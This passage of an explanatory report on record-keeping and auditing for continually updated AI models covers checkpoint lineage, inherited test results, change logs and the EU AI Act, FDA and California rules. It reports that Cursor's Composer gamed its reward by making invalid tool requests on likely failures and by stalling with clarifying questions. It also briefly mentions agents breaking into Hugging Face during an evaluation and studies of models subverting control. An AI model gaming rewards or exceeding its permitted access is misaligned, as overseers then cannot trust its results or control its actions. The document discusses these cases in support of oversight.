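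An auditor examining such data needs to know which checkpoint produced each example. Cursor needs to know this too, because its training method assumes that the examples come from the version it is updating. This is a rare case in which developers already have a practical reason to keep the record an auditor needs.

Models can also learn to exploit the way developers collect the data. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no negative reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and they changed the reward. To trace either behavior,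 an auditor would need the rules for discarding examples and calculating rewards as well as the examples.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe developers using the same user logs to fine-tune models and to build regression tests that reflect real use. The record should show which conversations were used for each purpose. Otherwise, a model may score well on conversations it has already learned from.

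### Test results that expire

Suppose a developer updates a medical assistant every six hours, producing 28 versions a week. A full evaluation takes 72 hours, so the developer has released 12 more versions by the time it ends. If the developer fully tests one version a week, the other 27 rely on inherited evidence, meaning test results from a different version.

The position is actually slightly worse than this. Call the first tested version 0, and suppose the next evaluation starts a week later with version 28:

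| Hours since version 0 went live | Live version | Latest version with full results | Updates since that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 168 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 239 | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| 240 | 40 | 28 | 12 |

The live version is always at least 12 updates ahead of the latest version with results, and sometimes 39 ahead. While version 28 is live, the only evidence for it also comes from earlier versions, because the developer replaces it 66 hours before its own results arrive.

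To justify inheriting a result, the developer has to show that the updates since that test have not used up the safety margin. Suppose version 0 gave dangerous advice in 1% of test conversations and the limit is 2%. If the rate rises evenly to the limit over 39 updates, each update adds about 0.026 percentage points. Comparing each version with the one before would almost certainly miss such a small rise, so the rate could double while every version passed. For the rise to be twice the standard error, the developer would need about 1.2 million independent test conversations per version.

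Comparing every new version with version 0 is much easier, because the developer then has to detect a rise of one percentage point. With about 1,200 conversations per version, that rise is twice the standard error, and a test of that size could fit into six hours. Cursor tests new Composer checkpoints partly in case they are worse than the previous one. This is sensible, but a slow decline could go unnoticed unless Cursor also compares them with an older version.

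A short test provides evidence only about the properties it measures. If the full evaluation takes 72 hours because experts spend days trying to get the model to reveal patients' records, 1,200 routine conversations cannot replace it. The developer needs another reason to believe the result still holds, such as evidence that the updates do not change the relevant behaviour.

Experiments on continual learning suggest that developers should not assume this. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught a small language model 20 invented facts, one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last update, the model answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly if each update had repeated a single statement, and 46% if each had used 24 varied examples.

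They also varied the training for an original fact separately from the training for ten later ones. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the original by 37.6 percentage points. How they taught the original fact made no clear difference. Even with perfect records of version 0, an auditor therefore couldn't tell whether the model still knew something 12 updates later without also having records of those updates.

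A model can also seem to have forgotten a fact that it partly retains. When models trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original increase in the statement's log-probability remained. A developer that trained a model to stop giving out dangerous information therefore couldn't conclude from its failed answers that the information was gone. These experiments used small models learning single facts. Commercial updates that mix many examples may cause less forgetting, but a developer would have to measure that.

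### When companies hold different parts of the record

Continual updates are harder to trace when several companies contribute to them. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot is best placed to keep records of how it made Kimi, and Cursor to keep records of the later training. A bank whose programmers use Composer would have the instructions they gave it and a record of which code they kept. None of these companies has an authoritative record of the whole system.

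The bank's data may also be the most sensitive part. If programmers' corrections help to train the next version, an auditor who wants to trace a change may need to see confidential code. The companies could instead keep their own records and exchange content hashes, so that each could later confirm which artefact the others meant. The provider would also need to send the bank a signed notice of each update and attach a version identifier to every answer. Without that identifier, the bank could not match even a perfect log of answers to the provider's log of models.

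Merging the records isn't always desirable, but the companies should agree on whose record is authoritative for each part. Cursor's can be authoritative for which checkpoint it served at a given time, and the bank's for which instructions it sent. If their records of an exchange disagree, the auditor should keep both and investigate, because choosing one in advance could hide the error.

### Keeping or rebuilding past versions

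Pinned snapshots are the simplest fix. The provider gives a version its own permanent name, leaves it unchanged and lets people keep using it. If a model with a one-terabyte checkpoint is updated every six hours, saving every version would take 28 terabytes a week, or about 1.5 petabytes a year, which a large developer can afford. Running all the old versions for customers would cost much more because it ties up expensive chips, so the developer might keep most of them only as files for auditors.

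This doesn't work for Monolith, whose models usually take up several terabytes. Saving a three-terabyte model every minute would require more than four petabytes of storage a day. A change log needs much less space. The developer saves one complete starting point and then records each change, so that anyone with both can rebuild a later state. In an example from Liu, Zou and colleagues, 100,000 users or items change in a minute and each takes up 4 kilobytes. That comes to 400 megabytes a minute, or less than 600 gigabytes a day.

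An auditor could then load a saved copy of the live model from midnight and apply the changes in order up to three in the afternoon. This avoids repeating the training, which would probably give different weights. The log would have to record when each live server applied each change. It would also have to include deletions, since Monolith removes the numbers for inactive users. Because the log would contain data about individuals, a developer that has to erase somebody's data may no longer be able to rebuild every past state exactly.

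Engineers often design snapshots for purposes other than auditing. Liu, Zou and colleagues use theirs to recover from failures. They calculated that in a system with 1,000 servers and 15 million daily users, losing one server every ten days would erase a day of feedback from about 15,000 people. They accepted this loss because it had almost no effect on the quality of recommendations. But if one of those people asked why the system had recommended a particular video, an auditor might find that the relevant update no longer existed.

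Language-model developers can keep similar logs. If *W*<sub>0</sub> is the set of weights at the start and *Δ*<sub>i</sub> is the change made by update *i*, then

*W*<sub>n</sub> = *W*<sub>0</sub> + *Δ*<sub>1</sub> + *Δ*<sub>2</sub> + … + *Δ*<sub>n</sub>

The developer should save the changes, not just the instructions for producing them. The auditor has to add the changes in their original order, because rounding can make the result depend on the order. If the developer also saves a content hash of each live version when releasing it, the auditor can confirm that the rebuilt version is the right one.

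### Ranges instead of fixed baselines

A conventional baseline freezes a set of artefacts. For a model that is supposed to change, a developer could instead freeze the limits of that change. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for a model's weights. Many released models store each weight in four bits, which allows only 16 codes. If two neighbouring codes stand for 0.2 and 0.3, every weight between 0.2 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2. The method adds new facts by moving each weight only within the range that rounds to its existing code.

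Anyone can then recover the released model exactly by rounding the weights. The update is a separate file, so an operator can also remove it by subtracting it. Liu, Lu and colleagues tested the method on a model with 8 billion parameters. After each of six updates, all 6.9 billion weights covered by the limits rounded back to their released values.

An auditor could check this range quickly, but a model can stay within it and still be useless. In one experiment, the researchers moved a training run's weights back inside the limits after the run had already failed. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was about 2 million, while working models in the study scored below 30. Successful updates also had side effects. Over one full cycle of updates, a model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 percentage points. Liu, Lu and colleagues explicitly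 don't claim that tests of the released model apply to the updated one. Their method does preserve a fixed reference point and a removable record of the change.

A useful baseline therefore also needs limits on behaviour. For the medical assistant, the limits might be dangerous advice in fewer than 2% of test conversations, refusals of ordinary medical questions in fewer than 5%, and a drop of no more than two points on a test of drug interactions. The developer would freeze these limits, the tests and the fully evaluated version used for comparison. A version that went outside any limit would need a full evaluation before release. The developer could change the limits only by approving a new baseline.

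### Deciding when to test again

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for action after a change:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeats the full evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Updates the documentation |
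| Component | A change to instructions, filters, retrieval, routing, tools or similar parts | Logs and discloses the change by a deadline |

The drift trigger is easy to run because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. Between March and June 2023, the average length of GPT-4's answers in the prime-number test fell from 638 characters to 4. Software could have flagged that change immediately, and a person could then have checked whether it mattered. The component trigger catches small edits with unexpected effects, such as the instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude Code worse.

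Routine retraining changes the weights, which aren't on the list of components. It would therefore count only if the tests for capability or drift detected a difference, so a harmful change that those tests don't cover could go unnoticed. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers might optimise for the chosen prompts while other behaviour drifted. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, so somebody would still have to decide how much change is too much.

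A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, can link these triggers to the claims they affect. In a dynamic safety case, software monitors the conditions that each claim's evidence depends on and flags the claim when a condition no longer holds.

For example, the claim that the medical assistant rarely gives dangerous advice might rest on the full evaluation of version 0. The safety case could accept that evidence for up to 40 updates, as long as the output filter stays the same and the short test finds no rise of a percentage point or more in dangerous advice. If someone replaces the filter, the software flags this claim, so staff know which test to repeat. It does not flag a claim about how the company stores patients' records.

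The conditions are hard to set. If the evidence is valid only for identical weights, then after six hours the software will flag every claim about the model's behaviour. If the conditions are too loose, it may never flag anything. A flag also achieves little unless somebody has the authority to stop the updates or restore an earlier version. The software can monitor only the hazards that people wrote into the case.

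### How regulators approve changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices have had to decide which changes a manufacturer can make without asking again. A US law of December 2022 lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. The FDA explains what to include in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

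1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The guidance explicitly covers "continuous learning", in which software changes the AI model automatically. It isn't legally binding, but if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seek to have it seized. A manufacturer can still skip a planned change or submit a new application for it.

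The law also guards against gradual drift. Manufacturers can get many devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan. This resembles comparing every version of the medical assistant with version 0. The changed device can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

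The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in certain medical devices or in hiring. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

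These obligations are not yet in force. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the EU has postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The rule will also matter to customers, because a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. It would then need enough of the original records to show that the modified system complies.

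Both schemes suit products whose changes people can describe in advance. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its scan-reading software on images from a new scanner, and require it to be at least as accurate as before. But a general-purpose assistant that learns from its users could change in almost any way, and a plan broad enough to allow all those changes would give a regulator very little to assess.

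### Auditing the process or the model

These regulatory schemes suggest that developers could keep the digital thread workable by making the update process its main unit. The baseline would then consist of the data filters, rewards, training code, tests, limits and approval rules. Developers would still record each checkpoint, but as the output of an approved process. People would have time to examine the process because it changes less often than the model.

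A process audit can also find faults that are hard to see in the model. Composer learned to make broken tool requests because Cursor discarded the examples that contained them. A reviewer of the data-collection rules could have spotted that incentive, but it would have been hard to detect in the weights of any one checkpoint. Correcting the rule also improved the training of every later version.

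Process audits alone may provide too little information about the model now running. Factory inspectors can approve a production line and test a sample of parts because one bad part doesn't usually cause the next. But each AI checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights and learns from people's reactions to it, so errors can accumulate. Cursor tested Composer before every release, and the model still learned to put off risky edits. If the medical assistant recommends a dangerous dose to a patient, investigators will also need to know which version gave that answer, and they can't learn that from a process certificate.

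The right balance depends on how tightly the process limits changes to the model. A process audit can provide strong evidence about software that reads one kind of scan, has a fixed set of outputs and is independently tested after every update. It provides much weaker evidence about a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. The thread for such an assistant needs an approved process, regular full tests of actual versions, and a change log from which an auditor can rebuild the version behind any answer.

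Developers could also release updates less often, though how much they would lose depends on the product. Liu, Zou and colleagues scored a model on how well it ranked adverts that people clicked above those they didn't. On a public dataset, the model scored about 79.4 without updates, 79.66 with updates every five hours and 79.80 with updates every half hour. Five-hourly updates brought roughly two thirds of the benefit of half-hourly ones. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved the score by 14% to 18% over ordinary batch training, so some products may lose much more from waiting.

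The developer of the medical assistant could give its six-hourly updates to a small group of volunteers and release one fully tested version a week to everyone else. Most patients would then use the exact version that was tested, but they would get improvements at least three days later. Training would probably be slower, because a small group produces less data and Cursor found that learning from live use requires large batches.

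## What the law requires and what auditors are allowed to see

The developer of the medical assistant could keep a complete change log and never show it to anyone. Outsiders can use such records only if the law requires developers to keep them and either the law or the developer gives access. As of December 2026, the main laws mostly require documents about the separate parts of a thread and rarely require links between them.

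| Law | Start date | Main records | Links required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Technical documentation, event logs | A few, described in prose |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 for new models | Model documentation, public summary of training data | Almost none |
| California AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Public summary of training datasets | None |
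| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, report on each new frontier model | None below the level of the model |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The reasons given in its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

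Many older systems will be exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties will apply to stand-alone systems already on the market in December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private company's hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and is never substantially modified might therefore never need the documentation.

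Under Article 11, the provider must write the technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, and several of them would belong in a digital thread. The provider has to explain how the current version relates to earlier ones, which pretrained systems the provider used, why it made its main design choices and where the training data came from. It must also include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

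These records are useful, but a provider can supply them all as a long written report. Annex IV doesn't require an identifier, such as a content hash, linking a signed test report to the exact configuration customers use. An auditor could read that version 3 passed without knowing which of several configurations labeled "version 3" was tested.

The European Commission's *Article 12* covers logs of the system in use. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. The most specific rules are for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Together, these entries form a small linked record of a decision, but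 they omit the version of the AI model that made the match, so an auditor might not be able to trace the decision any further back.

The retention periods are also mismatched. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but not the datasets and checkpoints it describes. Article 19 requires them to keep the automatic logs for only six months, unless other law requires longer. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, up to five years to act on an infringement involving the systems it supervises. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone in January 2028 and an investigation starts in 2030, the documentation should still exist, but the log of the rejection may not.

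The AI Office can order a company to keep data and documents, but the order helps only if it arrives before the company deletes them. The Office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and those built into very large online platforms. It can order these companies to explain their systems and give it access to them. It can also inspect and copy records and appoint outside auditors. Its inspectors can enter premises only in the EU, and many frontier developers do most of their work elsewhere, but the Office can also inspect remotely. If a company won't cooperate, daily penalties can reach 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

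The strongest requirement for links concerns companies that depend on one another. A company that supplies a model for somebody else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. This could be the legal basis for a federated thread. However, when somebody turns another company's system into a high-risk one, that company doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly prohibited that use.

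### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, must already document how they trained and tested their models, give other companies the information they need to build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Office's full enforcement role began on 2 August 2026. ComplexDiscovery pointed out that the Omnibus did not change this date.

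A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a form for the documentation. Developers describe the model's architecture, the reasons for the main training choices, the origin of the data and the computing power used. They also list any general-purpose models from which this one descends, which records its lineage. Developers can identify the model by a content hash if they distribute the weights, or by a web address if they only host it. A web address names a model without specifying its exact weights, so for most of the best-known commercial models the form may not show which checkpoint it describes.

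The form specifies which answers go to companies that build on the model and which go to regulators only on request. Developers who sign the Code's transparency chapter agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years. But under the Omnibus, codes of practice have only "limited legal effect", and following one doesn't create a presumption that the developer has complied with the law.

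The public summary is less detailed. Developers describe their main datasets and list the web domains from which they scraped the most content. They don't have to state which training stage or checkpoint used each source. If they keep training the model, they generally update the summary every six months, so a model that changes every six hours would go through about 730 versions between updates.

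### US state laws

California's AB 2013 also requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of where their datasets came from, whether the data was bought or licensed, whether it contains personal information, and how it was cleaned. A developer can comply with a single web page that covers all the datasets together. An outsider can't tell from that page which versions of the model a faulty dataset affects.

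SB 53, another California law, applies to developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe the redactions as far as they can. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which preserves evidence that the public can't read but a court or regulator might later demand. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to impose similar duties from January 2027.

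### A missing rule in US defence acquisition

The US Department of Defense might require more when it buys AI, given its policy on digital threads. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the department's rules are specific enough for a programme office to follow. They used Policy Scenario Analysis, in which analysts invent a programme and take it through the plans and decisions that the rules prescribe. Studying real programmes would have taken years and required access to internal documents.

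Their invented system, Targeting AI, combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. For comparison, they took a conventional program for planning fuel-efficient flights through the same steps. They divided the work into five episodes, covering data rights, testing, security and traceability, maintenance, and human oversight. They rated the guidance in each episode as explicit, partial or absent.

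Only the guidance on testing was explicit, and even that depended on supplementary documents that a programme office might overlook. The other four ratings were partial. Traceability was rated partial because the rules do not clearly require a record for each release that links the versions of the data, the training settings, the weights, the software dependencies and the deployed configuration. If Targeting AI recommended the wrong target, the office might be unable to tell whether someone had exploited the code, poisoned the data or tampered with the model. The flight planner doesn't have this problem, because ordinary configuration control is generally enough to trace its releases.

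One person assigned all the ratings, and both programmes are fictional, so the study can't show how often real offices lack such records. But the finding about the missing rule depends less on judgement than the ratings do, because a single clear clause would disprove it. Instruction 5000.97, which is on the study's list of documents, is the obvious place to look for such a clause, but its traceability provision is only a recommendation and covers engineering models. The list dates from November 2025, so it includes the 2020 instruction on engineering rather than the 2026 one.

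Lugo and Davis recommend adding a branch for AI to the existing software process and specifying what the current plans must contain. Meanwhile, a programme office can ask for the record in its contract, but would need to ask early to avoid the delays that Air Force testers faced.

### What embedded assessors can see

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI agents to break into Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July. That problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

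In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks. According to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian-language *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look under the Hood* (2026), the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

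METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the October announcement. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second auditor would also need access inside Anthropic to test them.

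OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

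OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that many AI safety researchers said the company's new programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, a separate agreement in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz considers this claim plausible.

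METR's team at Anthropic is the most likely to be able to query development records directly, because it has its own internal tools. It can trace a checkpoint to its data only if those tools allow it and Anthropic has recorded the links. Transluce's review covers evaluations after training, so questions about pretraining data would probably fall outside its scope. Apollo's scope includes training, but agreed rules limit its access. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

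### Two disputes over credit

Two disputes in September 2026 show that outsiders can check little of what a company says about its own training data. In the first, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 of its AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months. OpenAI denies seeing the work and says Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026).

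The prompts could in principle have reached the agents through training. The quickest way to rule this out would be a content hash of the model's checkpoint, deposited with an outside party before Buckmaster's first prompt. If training finished after that prompt, an auditor would need the full list of datasets added since then, including any that came from users' conversations.

Neither record would settle Buckmaster's main complaint, that people at OpenAI heard about the method. An auditor investigating it would need the agents' original instructions, any later messages from staff, and a dated decision record explaining why OpenAI chose this approach. Logs showing who opened Buckmaster's conversations would also help. Even together, these records would not include informal spoken remarks.

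The second dispute concerns an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found it after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported that Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

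In both statements, Anthropic says that something did not happen, so an auditor would need complete records to confirm them. The auditor could check the training data against the lineage graph, and the biology team's access against the logs of the system that stores the transcripts. To check Mestre's explanation, the auditor would instead need the full history of the search, including every human instruction and the candidates that the agents or staff rejected. That history might show that a biologist had steered the agents towards the right family of enzymes, but not where the biologist got the idea. The two groups could also have found the same thing independently.

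In both cases, the company holds most of the evidence, but the complainant has copies of the conversations and could let an auditor use them, which would remove one privacy objection. However, the assessors now working inside the two companies are there to study risk, and researchers who think a company has used their ideas have no obvious way to request a search.

### Reasons for keeping records closed

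Companies have legitimate reasons to refuse such searches. The details of a data mix or a reward could save a competitor months of work, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. xAI, the maker of Grok, sued California in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 would force it to reveal trade secrets. Records of safeguards could also help attackers. A data licence may forbid the developer to share the data, even with an auditor.

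Good records can also be used in court against the company that kept them. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company is easier to sue when its records show exactly which files it used, so its lawyers may prefer to delete records early. But the company also needs records to defend itself, so the risk of a lawsuit is a poor reason to keep none. OpenAI and Anthropic could have answered their critics more convincingly with evidence that an outsider had already verified.

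Privacy law sometimes requires providers to delete data. Under the Omnibus, a provider of a high-risk system can, in exceptional cases, use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. It must not let other parties access the data and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The provider has to record why it needed the data, so an auditor may be able to read the reason, but may not be able to repeat the test after the data are deleted. The provider could keep the code, the totals for each group and a content hash of the deleted file. These would let an auditor check the arithmetic, but not whether the provider had put people in the right groups.

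Keeping records also costs money, which is hardest on small companies. The Omnibus lets companies with fewer than 750 employees, and below certain financial limits, submit simplified documentation. Automating the record-keeping may help more. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues collect evidence while the training code runs, including content hashes of the data and weights, a list of the software and details of the hardware. Developers add a few lines around their existing code and don't have to change the training itself. Linked evidence could also help a bank that has to report the same incident under four sets of rules, each with its own form and deadline, because it might not have to assemble the facts four times.

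### Access without publication

Most of these objections are to publishing records and are weaker against showing them to a limited audience. Under graded access, the public might get a summary, customers the identity and limits of the version they use, and a regulator or embedded assessor the underlying records. The Code of Practice form already divides its answers this way. Graded access works only if someone at the most trusted level examines the records and doesn't depend on the company for income. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

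A developer can also prove one fact about its training data without revealing the rest. Suppose OpenAI had hashed every document in a model's training data, sorted the hashes and committed to the sorted list. To show that one of Buckmaster's prompts was absent, it would reveal the two adjacent hashes on either side of where the prompt's hash would be. Buckmaster would learn nothing else about the data. But this would rule out only exact copies, because a paraphrase has a different hash. An auditor would also have to confirm that the list covered all the training data. Cryptographic proofs could help with that for small models, but not yet for frontier training.

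When records are spread over several companies, an auditor could query them where they are held. If a dataset proved faulty, each company would search its own lineage graph for descendants and return only their content hashes. The auditor would match the hashes across companies, then inspect a sample of the records to check that the companies had answered honestly. Cesarano and Monperrus doubt that the existing attestation formats, SLSA and in-toto, can represent lineage that has many parents and crosses organisations. An in-toto attestation can list several inputs, so the format may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. Getting every company to answer is harder. The written agreements that the AI Act requires between providers and their suppliers would be a sensible place for that duty.

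Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems can get full access to the documentation and to the training and test data. Where appropriate, they can do this through a software interface, so the data need not leave the company. The Omnibus extends this power to the AI Office. The access is still mainly to files, so if the provider never recorded which dataset was used to train which checkpoint, the authority will have to work that out for itself.

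### Documents that never stop a release

A more basic objection is that companies may produce these records but never use them to refuse a release. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues write that most teams treat compliance as paperwork, separate from the code that trains the model, so by the time an auditor asks for proof "the evidence is six months old". Better tools could add to the problem by producing impressive files that nobody reads.

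The AI Act offers only partial protection. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones can currently require outside assessment before sale. The maker of a hiring tool does its own assessment, and outsiders may not open the documentation until something goes wrong. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI will see more, and sooner, but their main power is to publish what they find.

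Investigators can use unread records after an accident, and people may take more care over a document they have to sign, but this does little for the people the accident harmed. A developer that wanted its records to affect releases could make the release gate reject any candidate with a missing link or an expired test, and require a named person to justify each exception. It could then publish how many candidates the gate rejected and how many exceptions managers allowed. If the gate has rejected nothing in two years, an auditor should submit a candidate with a deliberately broken record to check whether the gate rejects it.
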